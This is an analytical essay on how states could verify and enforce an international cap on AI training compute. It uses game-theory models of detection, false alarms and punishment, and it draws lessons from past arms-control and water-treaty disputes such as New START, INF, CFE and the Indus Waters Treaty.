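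Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generous tit-for-tat with contrite tit-for-tat and Pavlov. Under contrite tit-for-tat, a player who cheated by mistake accepts the other's retaliation without retaliating in turn. Pavlov switches moves whenever the previous payoff was low, and it was not robust. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit-for-tat restored cooperation even faster against players who had adapted, without letting anyone exploit it.

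Contrition would suit an accidental overrun. If a company in B exceeds the cap by mistake, B's government can admit it and accept a penalty without retaliating. But Wu and Axelrod studied errors in carrying out a choice, not errors in observing one, such as a false alarm. If B's site really is a smelter, B has done nothing wrong and will see A's retaliation as the first offence. Contrition can end a dispute only if both sides can establish who started it, and an inspection is one of the few ways to do that.

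### What A loses when detection falls

The same game can show how much verification an agreement needs. Suppose that B cheats in secret while A complies, and that A ends cooperation for good once it finds out. The calculation uses five quantities:

- T = 5, B's payoff in each round that it cheats undetected
- R = 3, each side's payoff while both comply
- P = 1, each side's payoff after cooperation ends
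- q, the chance in each round that A detects the cheating
- d, the discount factor, which measures how much B values the next round compared with this one.

A discount factor of 0.9 means that B values a benefit next round at 90% of the same benefit now. B might be impatient, or it might see a 10% chance each round that the agreement will collapse for some other reason.

If V is the total value of cheating to B, then:

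V = T + d × [q × P/(1 − d) + (1 − q) × V]

B gets T now. In the next round it either faces a permanent breakdown, worth P/(1 − d), or is still undetected and in the same position as before. Complying forever is worth R/(1 − d). Cheating does not pay if V is no greater than this, which works out as:

q ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / (d(R − P))

The numerator grows with the temptation to cheat, and the denominator grows with what B loses when cooperation ends. At d = 0.9, the required chance of detection is about 11% per round.

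Suppose that inspections, chip records and satellites together give A a 40% chance of detecting a violation each round. Compliance is worth 30 to B and cheating only 18.7. A then bars B's inspectors, B bars A's in return, and A has to rely on satellites and spies. If A's chance of detecting a violation drops to 5%, cheating becomes worth 37.6 to B, so A's intended punishment has made violation profitable. B can no longer inspect A's data centres either, so A now has the same incentive to cheat.

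In this example, A could still safely give up some verification, because cutting the chance of detection from 40% to 20% would leave cheating unprofitable. The margin is smaller if B's leaders care less about the future. At d = 0.7, deterring cheating requires a 43% chance of detection, so even the original inspections would not be enough.

### False alarms and the length of a punishment

Ending cooperation for good is a strong deterrent if A never makes a mistake. But suppose A's monitoring raises a false alarm about B in 5% of rounds. The chance of getting through ten rounds without one is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If each round lasts three months, the chance that a false alarm will end the agreement within two and a half years is about 40%, even if B has done nothing wrong.

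False alarms also weaken deterrence. B gains less from complying if A may end the agreement anyway, so the value of compliance falls from 30 to 23.8. A must then detect real cheating in at least 21% of rounds to deter it, nearly twice the earlier figure.

Temporary punishments waste less than permanent ones because cooperation can resume after a false alarm. Suppose the parties respond to an alarm by ending cooperation for a fixed number of rounds, during which each earns 1, and then start again. If A detects 40% of cheating and has false alarms in 5% of rounds, a break of four rounds is slightly too short to deter B, but five rounds are enough. Compliance is then worth 26.9 to B, compared with 23.8 under permanent punishment.

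After a fixed break, the two sides must also trust each other enough to start again. If inspections had stopped for 15 months, neither would know what the other had trained, which is another reason to suspend only the cap.

### What the model leaves out

The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are conventional in game theory, and nobody has measured them for an AI treaty. The model's most serious flaw is its assumption that A can take away B's future gains as soon as it catches B. In AI, B might use a few months of secret training to build a lead that it keeps even after it is caught.

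Suppose that B's lead is worth an extra 1.5 a round after A catches it, so B earns 2.5 instead of 1. The required chance of detection then rises from 11% to 44%, so A's 40% chance no longer deters B. If the lead raises B's earnings after detection to 3 or more a round, even certain detection in the first round would not deter it. A must then find the hidden chips before the run is complete, because no later punishment can make up for the loss.

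The model also has only two players and treats every violation as equally serious. With three or more parties, enforcement depends on who feels threatened. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, while East Asian members showed little interest in Iraq's. C may likewise do nothing about B's site if C thinks the site threatens only A.

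The model is still useful for comparing responses. A should prefer a response that harms B more than B gains from the violation, that A can undo if B turns out not to have committed one, and that does not make the next violation harder to detect.

### Six responses compared

| Response | Leverage over B | Can A undo it? | Effect on information |
|---|---|---|---|
| More monitoring of B | Modest: costs B money, time and some secrecy | Yes | Increases it |
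| Loss of privileges | Modest, if B values them | Yes | Little, if B's reporting duties continue |
| Sanctions or chip controls | Strong if B imports its chips, but slow | Mostly | Little, though smuggling makes chip records less reliable |
| Training above the cap to match B | Moderate: removes B's advantage | No, because A keeps the model | Little, if inspections continue |
| Closing inspections | Depends on how much B values its access to A | Yes, but the gap in the record may remain | Reduces it sharply if B does the same |
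| Sabotage or force | Strong at first, then hard to predict | No | Probably reduces it, since B may expel inspectors |

### Monitoring the suspect more closely

More monitoring is usually the best first step, because it produces evidence and puts some pressure on B. If it raises A's chance of detecting cheating from 40% to 60% a round, the value of cheating falls from 18.7 to about 16.3 in the simple model without false alarms. If B is innocent, the extra inspections should help clear it.

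Baker and colleagues propose escalating steps, in which a permanent commission of experts could handle the first requests for clarification. Closer investigation might then mean sampling more chips or interviewing more staff. These investigations are expensive, and careless operators face more of them, so honest operators have a reason to keep good records.

If doubts remain, B could allow the tests on its computers to reveal more than a yes or no. People, starting with B's own employees, could also check records that only automated programs had examined. As a last resort, A's inspectors might read B's code. Each step gives A better evidence but exposes more of B's secrets, so B may resist even if it is honest. General law does not let A impose these steps, so the treaty must provide for them or B must agree.

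Baker and colleagues suggest a temporary shutdown for extreme cases, but this would assure A only about the clusters that B has declared. To stop a training run at a hidden data centre, A would have to demand that B shut down the suspected site.

Partial penalties also address the risk that B might commit a series of small violations and keep each one too ambiguous to prove. Suppose B gains 2 from each of five such violations and would lose 20 under the full penalty, which requires proof. B could gain 10 without being penalized. If the parties imposed a fifth of the penalty for every ambiguous finding, B would lose 4 for each violation, twice what it gained.

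An honest B would also pay 4 after a false alarm, so the penalty should be refundable, for example a deposit that the treaty body returns when inspectors clear the site. An ambiguous finding cannot safely justify a countermeasure, so the parties would have to write the penalties into the treaty or limit themselves to withdrawing favours they never owed.

### Privileges, sanctions and chips

An AI treaty can give members privileges that are easy to remove and restore. Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, members can normally buy AI chips from one another, while non-members generally cannot buy them. The council could require case-by-case approval of B's purchases until B opens the site. Other privileges might include renting computers abroad or joining shared research projects. Even if B loses a vote or a seat, it should still have to report. Otherwise, it may treat the penalty as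 a partial release from the treaty.

Chip controls can put more pressure on B because few companies make the essential equipment. Scher and colleagues note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. They also acknowledge that China has its own emerging supply chain. An embargo would therefore hurt B far more if B relies on imports than if B is China.

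An embargo also works slowly. Suppose B's chips last four years and their ages are evenly spread. If B could not replace any of them, it would lose a quarter of its computing capacity in a year, and about a seventh in the 200 days its hidden site needs to reach the cap. B could therefore finish the run on the chips it already has.

Switching off chips remotely would be much faster. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a proposed device that would sit beside an AI chip and prove to others how the chip's owner had used it. The device could also require the chip to have a regularly renewed digital licence to operate. If B claimed that thousands of chips had gone missing, the authorities could refuse to renew their licences. The chips would then be useless at a secret site, while B's declared data centres could keep running.

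B will be reluctant to install monitoring devices that A can also use to shut down B's economy. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with verification mechanisms that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The MIRI draft would let its council disable chips remotely if inspectors could not verify how the owners were using them. Because the council would decide by consensus, each founding member could probably block the shutdown of its own chips.

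Broader economic sanctions have a mixed record. Iklé expected them to affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and he doubted that injured countries would maintain sanctions once they conflicted with more important policies. Roberts is more optimistic about sanctions that many countries apply together. He reports that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States in the 1990s, said sanctions were instrumental in changing North Korea's decisions. But other governments may find it easier to dispute A's evidence than to join the sanctions, so A will need evidence that it can share.

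### Matching B above the cap

A could also exceed the cap by as much as B did. This is restoration in Iklé's sense, since it puts both parties back where they might have been without a treaty. Iklé may have underestimated how well this deters a cheat that values the treaty. In the game, B falls from 3 to 1 when A stops cooperating, and that loss makes detection effective. But if B would rather race than comply, matching takes away nothing B wanted to keep.

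Matching also depends on accurate measurement. Suppose that B trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations and A overestimates this by 25%. A then trains one with 1.5 × 10²⁷. If B also overestimates by 25% and matches its estimate, it uses about 1.9 × 10²⁷, and if A repeats its error, its next model uses about 2.3 × 10²⁷. The compute used to train the largest model has nearly doubled after three responses, even though each side intended only to match the other.

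A would therefore need inspectors in B to carry out this response safely. A should announce an upper limit for its own run, let B and C verify that limit, and declare the resulting model. It would also need a legal basis for exceeding a cap that it is obliged to C to respect. The response still produces a larger and perhaps more dangerous model, so A should reserve it for cases where falling behind would be worse.

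### Closing inspections in return

Aarne and Petrie expect states in a verification-based agreement to respond to non-compliance in other ways, "likely including ceasing to verify and comply themselves", although they acknowledge that this would put everyone in more danger. They think such an agreement could still be stable because the victim can abandon its own restraint at once, which would leave the first state to cheat little time to build a lead.

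A simple model of a race between two powers supports this. Staying in the agreement is worth 1 to each power, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, cheating is worthwhile only if the first power to cheat has more than a 74% chance of winning when no catastrophe occurs, because 1/(1.5 × 0.9) = 0.74. Quick detection should keep that chance much closer to 50%.

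The result depends heavily on how much governments value winning. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, a 56% chance is enough to make cheating attractive. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the model counts defeat by a rival as no better than a global catastrophe. Governments would probably prefer defeat to catastrophe, which makes cheating somewhat more tempting than it is in the model.

Their argument supports letting A stop *complying* quickly, but it gives much less support for letting A refuse *verification*. A can resume large training runs while B's inspectors are still in A's data centres.

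Aarne and Petrie also warn that an agreement based only on verification could unravel suddenly, because both sides would still have large numbers of unrestricted chips that they could quickly turn to forbidden work. Each side would have less reason to rush if it could see that the other had not yet done so. To repair trust after a violation, they suggest that the violator temporarily accept more intrusive inspections. This resembles the contrition that did well in Wu and Axelrod's tournaments, and it is possible only if the other side still wants to inspect.

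Even if A has a good reason to close inspections, such as B's inspectors stealing secrets, it could reduce access without ending it. In the example with false alarms, A needs at least a 21% chance of detecting cheating to deter B. If A cut inspections by a third, B did the same, and detection fell in proportion, A's chance would fall from 40% to about 27%. That would still deter B, provided that an undetected run would not give B a lasting lead.

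### Force under the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues intend the short deadlines in their draft to persuade states to wait for the council before they use force. If the council finds a violation, Article XI lets it require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions such as sabotage and military strikes. Article XII also lets a state take Protective Actions on its own as a last resort.

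Article XII includes safeguards against abuse of this power. The acting state may act only to prevent superintelligence, not to seize territory or change a government. It must publicly identify its target and state what would make it stop, although it may delay this for security reasons. The council reviews the action afterwards and can penalise it if it was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted.

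The article also forbids reprisals. Parties agree not to regard "measured" Protective Actions as provocative or answer them with sanctions or force. On a natural reading, B could not retaliate by expelling inspectors after A disabled one of B's data centres.

Scher and colleagues argue that governments would consider such action anyway, so a treaty should state the conditions openly. They cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges, discovered in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. These cases show that states sometimes use force to stop a dangerous programme, but not that doing so is lawful.

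The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but a training run that might later produce a dangerous system is much further from an attack. If a treaty conflicts with the Charter, the Charter prevails. A could argue that B consented to the strikes by joining the treaty, though it is doubtful that a state can give such broad consent in advance. That argument would not work against states that never joined, which Article XII also covers.

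The ban on reprisals would also be hard to maintain. B's government would face enormous pressure to respond, and could claim that the strike was not "measured". The council might be unable to settle the question, since each founder has a veto. If A had acted on bad evidence, no review could undo the damage. Roberts recalls that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan and then failed to persuade critics that anyone had made weapons there.

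### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. MAIM does not require a treaty. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. Each state knows this in advance and so has less reason to try.

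One advantage of the proposal over the repeated game is that it aims to stop B before B gains a lasting lead, instead of punishing B later. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that capable nations would probably threaten sabotage anyway if a rival's project seemed to endanger their survival. They think the right measures could make this situation more stable.

Critics doubt that the threat would work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that deterrence needs red lines that rivals can monitor, and the ability and will to act when someone crosses them. It suggests that large training runs might be relatively easy to sabotage, but questions whether a government could do so repeatedly. It adds that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation, since past sabotage has usually happened in wartime.

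MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds the red lines unclear and questions whether sabotage could deny a rival progress. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is also sceptical. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that a rival's projects are harder to observe than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. A false alarm could start a conflict, and the threat would have no effect on a project that went undetected.

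*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that deterrence works peacefully only if governments believe that moving ahead carries a substantial risk of sabotage or war. It predicts that any such regime will be temporary, because chips and algorithms will keep improving. But it does not reject deterrence altogether, because an unrestricted race also increases the risk of war, and deterrence might at least buy time to solve technical safety problems.

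Sabotage is hard to defend legally as a countermeasure. Wrecking a data centre may amount to a use of force. Even before a milder cyber operation, A would normally have to give notice and so lose surprise. If B's project breaks no treaty or other rule, A has no prior wrong to respond to.

The threat of sabotage could also undermine inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to verify each other's activities, but an inspector who learns where B keeps its chips and how it powers and cools them also learns what a saboteur would need to know. This concern is greater under the MIRI draft, because the United States and China would receive everything that its technical body learns. B might accept inspectors who report only whether it is complying, but it has good reason to refuse them if their notes could help A choose a target.

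## What happened when rival states stopped inspections and notifications

Governments have faced something like A's choice before, though not over AI. The best-documented disputes concern three arms control treaties that included the United States and Russia, the treaty that divides the Indus rivers between India and Pakistan, and military talks between the United States and China. In every case except the INF Treaty, a government cut off information or contacts that its rival had relied on. The INF Treaty's inspections had expired 18 years before the treaty collapsed.

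### New START

The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads and allowed each 18 inspections a year. By February 2023, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), published in the American Journal of International Law.

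The United States and Russia agreed to halt inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. When the United States gave notice of a new inspection on 8 August 2022, Russia exempted all its facilities from inspection, arguing that American visa and travel restrictions kept Russian inspectors out of the United States. In November, Russia called off a meeting of the treaty's joint commission four days before it was due to start. The State Department concluded in January 2023 that Russia had violated its duties to admit inspectors and to meet. Russia denied both charges.

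President Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending New START. The Russian Foreign Ministry gave two legal grounds that day. It alleged a material breach, claiming that the United States had removed more than 100 weapons from the treaty's count by renaming them or by converting them in ways that Russia could not verify. It also cited a fundamental change of circumstances, saying that Washington was seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" in the war in Ukraine. The treaty had a clause on withdrawal but none on suspension. The United States replied in March that the suspension was invalid and that Russia was still bound.

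Russia promised to keep to the limits on weapons. It also said it would go on announcing launches of long-range missiles under a separate agreement from 1988, which requires at least 24 hours' notice of each launch and its planned impact area. The two governments then stopped most other exchanges in stages:

| Duty | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Refused from August 2022 | Revoked Russian inspectors' visas on 1 June 2023 |
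| Notices on the status and location of missiles and launchers | Stopped on 28 February 2023 | Stopped on 1 June 2023 |
| Twice-yearly data on forces | Did not send the March 2023 update | Withheld its own update on 30 March 2023 |
| Telemetry (measurements that a missile transmits in flight) | Refused to meet to agree on an exchange | Announced on 1 June 2023 that it would send none |
| Launch notices under the 1988 agreement | Promised to continue | Continued |
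| Limits on weapons | Promised to continue | Continued |

The American steps followed the law of countermeasures closely. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) describes them as proportionate and reversible. It says the United States notified Russia in advance and offered to reverse them if Russia complied. The United States also kept sending notifications for three months after Russia stopped. On 15 May it published its weapon totals, a small part of the data it was withholding from Russia.

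Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, gave a slightly different reason in June. He said the steps would help ensure that Russia "does not receive benefits from a treaty they refuse to abide by". That sounds more like reciprocity for its own sake than an attempt to bring Russia back into compliance, and only that second aim justifies a countermeasure.

The measures put little pressure on Russia. Russia had not given notice of an inspection in the United States since February 2020, so revoking its inspectors' visas took away something it was not using. The treaty required telemetry only for a number of launches that both sides had agreed on, and they had agreed on none. When officials from the two countries talked in late May, Russia "refused to change their current course", according to a State Department official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms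 Control Proposal*.

The loss of information mattered because Russia was close to the limit. Its last declaration, for September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads, one fewer than the treaty allowed. Satellites can count silos and submarines, but they cannot easily show how many warheads are on a missile. Inspectors used to check this by picking one missile at a base. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed high confidence that Russia had not greatly exceeded the limits in 2024, but found that it might have gone over the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. The department said that inspections and data would not have removed all the uncertainty. Russia caused the loss of information before the United States withheld anything, and the American response did not restore it.

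In late March 2023 Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, appeared to tell reporters that Russia had stopped all notices, including those for test launches. A day later he said that Russia would keep sending launch notices. In November 2024 Russia used the same communication centre to warn the United States about half an hour before it fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine. The missile was probably not covered by the 1988 agreement, which covers only intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles. Russia seems to have sent the warning so that no one would mistake the launch for a nuclear attack.

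New START expired on 5 February 2026, since the parties had already used the one five-year extension it allowed. In September 2025 Russia had offered to keep to the limits for another year without verification, and President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). But hours after the treaty expired, he called for a new one (Sasipornkarn, 2026, *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*). Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, told a conference in Geneva that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate, RFE/RL reported. Russia said it would observe the old limits for as long as the United States did.

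The two sides' promises not to interfere with each other's satellites and other monitoring ended with New START, as NTI, a Washington non-profit, points out. Inspections under the treaty can no longer resume. The 1988 agreement on launch notices does not depend on New START and remains available, but neither government appears to have published a full record of its notices since February.

Talks have hardly begun. Putin said on 1 October 2026 that Russia was ready to negotiate, but on 20 October the Russian newspaper Vedomosti quoted Ryabkov as saying there was no bilateral dialogue. Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

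### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The ban had no end date, but the right to inspect ended after 13 years, on 31 May 2001. After that, each side relied on its own intelligence and a joint commission.

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, said that Russia had first fired the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and had then tested it at shorter ranges from a mobile one. The treaty allowed some long-range tests from fixed launchers if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, so neither set of tests looked like a violation on its own. Russia replied that the missile could fly only 480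 kilometres. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile-defence launchers in Romania that it claimed could fire cruise missiles.

Russia responded to the charge in January 2019 by showing the missile's launcher and canister to journalists and foreign military officers. The Americans did not attend. Seeing a canister does not establish how far the missile can fly, just as seeing the chips in B's data centre does not establish what someone trained on them. To settle the question, the two sides would have needed to agree in advance on which test records or measurements counted as proof.

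The United States claimed that Russia had materially breached the INF Treaty, and in December 2018 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. On 1 February 2019, he announced that the United States would suspend its obligations the next day and withdraw in six months, as the treaty permitted. The treaty's inspections had already ended, so the United States stopped observing the missile ban itself. The two governments continued New START inspections and launch notices despite the dispute.

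Putin announced on 2 February 2019 that Russia would also suspend the treaty, and he ordered research on new missiles. Russia did not destroy the 9M729 missile, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile beyond the treaty's 500-kilometre limit. Russia offered a moratorium on deploying such missiles, then declared in August 2025 that it no longer considered itself bound by one.

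The INF Treaty made its ban permanent but its verification temporary, and during its last five years neither side could produce evidence that the other would accept. Continuing the inspections might not have helped, because they covered places where the parties had made, stored or based the old missiles, and the 9M729 was a new missile. The right to visit a suspected site at short notice would have been more useful.

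### Conventional Armed Forces in Europe

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) capped the tanks, artillery, aircraft and other heavy weapons of its parties, which eventually numbered 30 states. It most closely resembles the agreement between A, B and C, because its parties had to decide what they owed to one violator and to everyone else.

Russia objected that NATO members would not ratify a 1999 update of the treaty until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised. Russia said ratification and the troop withdrawals were unrelated, and that the old treaty had become obsolete as NATO expanded. On 13 July 2007, Putin signed a decree suspending the treaty because of "exceptional circumstances" affecting Russia's security. That language resembles the treaty's withdrawal clause, but the treaty did not provide for suspension. Russia gave 150 days'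 notice, the period for a withdrawal, and stopped carrying out the treaty on 12 December 2007.

From then on Russia refused inspections, sent no treaty data and did not regard the limits as binding. It stayed in the Vienna Document, a separate, politically binding set of measures under which European governments share annual data on their forces and accept some inspections. It also attended meetings of the CFE Treaty's consultative group until March 2015.

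For almost four years, the other parties kept sending Russia their data and asking to inspect its bases. On 22 November 2011 the United States announced that it would no longer accept Russian inspections or give Russia its treaty data. NATO's other parties to the treaty, along with Georgia and Moldova, took the same position, bringing the total to 24 of the 30 parties. The United States said it would continue to observe the treaty's limits and perform all its duties towards the parties other than Russia. It also offered to tell Russia voluntarily about any significant change in American forces in Europe.

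This is the clearest example of a government withholding verification from one party alone. It was practical because each state sent its own data and received its own inspection requests, so nobody had to redesign a shared system. Russia may still have obtained the data through its ally Belarus, which remained a party and had a right to it. The measure did not bring Russia back, and Russia withdrew completely on 7 November 2023. The United States and its allies then suspended the treaty, with the US suspension taking effect on 7 December.

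The Vienna Document lasted longer than Russia's participation in the CFE Treaty, but it did not work well in an emergency. In February 2022, with Russian troops massed on its border, Ukraine used the document's procedure to demand an explanation within 48 hours. Russia did not answer, and it invaded on 24 February. Russia stopped providing its annual data in 2023.

### The Indus Waters Treaty

India and Pakistan's 1960 treaty gives India the use of three eastern rivers and Pakistan most of the water from three western ones, which flow into Pakistan from territory India controls. India may build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers within strict design rules. The treaty also requires the two countries to exchange river-flow data every month and warn each other of floods.

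On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed militants backed by Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day, India placed the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably abjures its support for cross-border terrorism" (quoted in Khan 2026, *The river in between*). In a letter on 24 April, India cited changes in population and energy needs, the security situation, and Pakistan's refusal to renegotiate the treaty. India called that refusal a breach.

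"Abeyance" has no settled meaning in treaty law. It looks most like suspension. India cited two grounds for suspension, breach and changed circumstances, along with a grievance about terrorism, which the water treaty does not address.

India stopped sharing routine data with Pakistan and stopped the meetings between the two countries' water commissioners. Bhutta (2026), in *Hague court upends India's IWT move*, reported in September 2026 that India was still not sharing the required data. But when the Tawi river rose in August 2025, the Indian High Commission in Islamabad warned Pakistan of possible flooding. India described the warning as humanitarian and sent others during the same floods. Pakistan passed the information to its disaster authorities but objected that India should have used the treaty's commission.

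The new route for warnings kept some people safer, but it let India choose which ones to send. In December 2025 Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, accused India of releasing water into the Chenab river without notice. Nobody is to blame for a monsoon flood, but notifying Pakistan of a dam release reveals how India is operating the dam and may invite a complaint.

Pakistan could not respond in kind with much effect, because the rivers flow towards it and India has little need of Pakistani data. It said it might hold other agreements with India in abeyance, warned that it would treat any diversion of its water as an act of war, and continued a case it had already brought before a Court of Arbitration in The Hague. The two countries fought for four days in May 2025 over the attack, and the ceasefire did not restore the treaty.

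India has never appeared before the court, which it considers illegal. The World Bank appointed a neutral expert and the court's chairman at the same time in 2022, and India argues that the treaty does not allow the expert and the court to consider the same questions. The court decided in 2023 that it had jurisdiction. In June 2025 it added that India's announcement had not removed that jurisdiction, as The Express Tribune's *Pakistan welcomes Court of Arbitration Award affirming IWT rights* notes. The International Court of Justice had rejected a similar argument from India in the 1972 aviation case.

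The court then held a three-day hearing on the suspension itself, which ended on 28 April 2026, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing* (2026). On 31 August it held unanimously that the treaty remained fully in force. India had not taken part, so the judges had to reconstruct its case from official statements. They found that neither sovereignty, the allegations of terrorism nor changed circumstances could justify a unilateral suspension. The judges also found that Pakistan's refusal to renegotiate was not a material breach, because no provision obliged it to negotiate amendments, ThePrint reported.

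The court also ordered India not to pour concrete above certain levels at the Ratle hydroelectric plant until 90 days after the neutral expert's decision, which Pakistan expects around July 2027. India must report on the construction schedule in the meantime. India rejected the award the same day and said the treaty would stay in abeyance, as CNA's *Tribunal says India cannot withdraw from water treaty with Pakistan* (2026) reported. In September India dismissed a letter Pakistan had circulated to the UN Security Council about the ruling.

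The award is one of the few modern decisions on whether a state may suspend a treaty on its own, and it favours a narrow reading of that right. It has had little practical effect so far. Ranjan, in *India and Pakistan’s water treaty was active for more than six decades*, notes that the court cannot compel India to comply, though Pakistan may use the ruling to seek diplomatic support. He adds that India has sped up its work on dams since 2025. A state in B's position would similarly find it easier to win a ruling that inspections must resume than to have inspectors admitted.

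### US-China military channels

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. China considered the visit a violation of American commitments on Taiwan. On 5 August its Foreign Ministry announced eight "countermeasures", in the loose diplomatic sense. The ministry gave no legal ground for closing military channels and did not claim that the United States had misused any of them.

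China cancelled talks between regional commanders, annual talks on defence policy, and meetings on safety at sea. It suspended cooperation in five other areas, including climate change and illegal drugs. China probably needed no legal excuse to end the first two sets of talks. It is less clear whether it needed one for the maritime meetings, since they rest on a 1998 agreement between the two countries.

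Embassies stayed open, and the American and Chinese defence ministers met in Cambodia that November. A telephone link between them also remained, but China declined a call that US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin requested with his counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023.

The United States protested and kept asking for talks, but did not close any channels in return. The two militaries continued to meet at close range. In June 2023 a Chinese warship crossed about 150 yards in front of an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese air intercepts in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. That period began almost a year before the channels closed, so the closure cannot explain the whole increase.

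Xi and President Biden agreed to restore military contacts when they met in California on 15 November 2023. The two countries' most senior officers spoke on 21 December, 503 days after China had closed the channels. Defence policy talks resumed in January 2024 and maritime talks in April. The regional commanders did not speak until September, 25 months after the closure. If inspections under an AI agreement stopped for 503 days, B's hidden site could perform two and a half times the operations that the cap allows.

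The practice continued after the return. China and the United States met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China declined to continue the talks because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association.

### What the disputes have in common

Except in the INF case, the main grievance was largely unrelated to the arrangement that suffered. Russia complained about the war in Ukraine and NATO expansion, India about terrorism, and China about Taiwan. The drafters of an AI treaty could likewise write excellent rules for breaches of its terms, such as B's hidden data centre, and still see inspections stop because of a dispute over trade or territory.

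Governments also gave up information more readily than limits. Both sides said they would respect New START's limits for three years after the data stopped, and the United States observed the CFE Treaty's limits for 12 years after it stopped sending Russia data. A ought to do the reverse over B's site, because suspending the cap and keeping the inspections would be safer.

The usual order is understandable because withholding a database costs nothing and a government can quickly reverse it, while building extra missiles is slow and expensive. AI might change this, because a company eager to train a larger model would welcome its government lifting the cap. A's government may therefore find it easier to suspend the cap than Washington did.

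Responding in kind did not restore compliance in any of the three cases where the injured side tried it. After the United States withheld New START data, Russia still refused to resume compliance. Most parties to the CFE Treaty stopped sharing data with Russia, which left the treaty 12 years later. When the United States suspended the INF Treaty, Russia responded by suspending it too. Only the US-China communication channels reopened, and in that case the United States had remained willing to talk.

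Three failures are too few to show that responding in kind cannot work. If it succeeded 37% of the time, three failures in a row would still occur about 25% of the time (0.63³ ≈ 0.25). Even with a 63% success rate, they would occur about 5% of the time. These calculations also assume that the cases are independent, but all three involved Washington and Moscow as their relations were deteriorating, and Russia might have stayed away whatever the United States did.

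The sample is also biased towards well-known disputes. A dispute that ends with a quiet phone call and a resumed inspection rarely attracts much attention, and a government that never cheats because it fears losing access leaves no case to study. The sample therefore probably makes reciprocity look less effective than it is. The US-China case, by contrast, may make American patience look more effective at reopening the channels than it was, because China may have wanted a calmer relationship for its own reasons.

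The record is more reliable on narrower points. Governments can withhold data from one party while still giving it to the others, as the CFE parties did, and a state can ignore a unanimous ruling. None of the four interruptions ended in less than 16 months. One was still going on when the treaty expired, another when a party withdrew, and a third in autumn 2026.

### Whether notices survive better in a separate agreement

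Drafters often conclude from the 1988 launch agreement that urgent notices should be in a separate instrument, so that they continue if the main treaty fails. The other exchanges in these disputes are a rough test of that claim. In another example, India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear facilities every 1 January under a 1988 agreement not to attack each other's facilities.

| Information or contact | Where the commitment was | What happened |
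|---|---|---|
| Russian and American launch notices | Separate agreement, also required by New START | Both sides said they would continue after 2023 |
| Russian and American notices on missile status | New START | Both sides stopped in 2023 |
| Russian data on conventional forces | CFE Treaty | Stopped in 2007 |
| Russian data on conventional forces | Vienna Document | Continued until 2023 |
| Indian river-flow data | Indus Waters Treaty | Stopped in 2025 |
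| Indian flood warnings | Indus Waters Treaty | Some continued through diplomats |
| Indian and Pakistani lists of nuclear facilities | Separate agreement | Continued in January 2026 |
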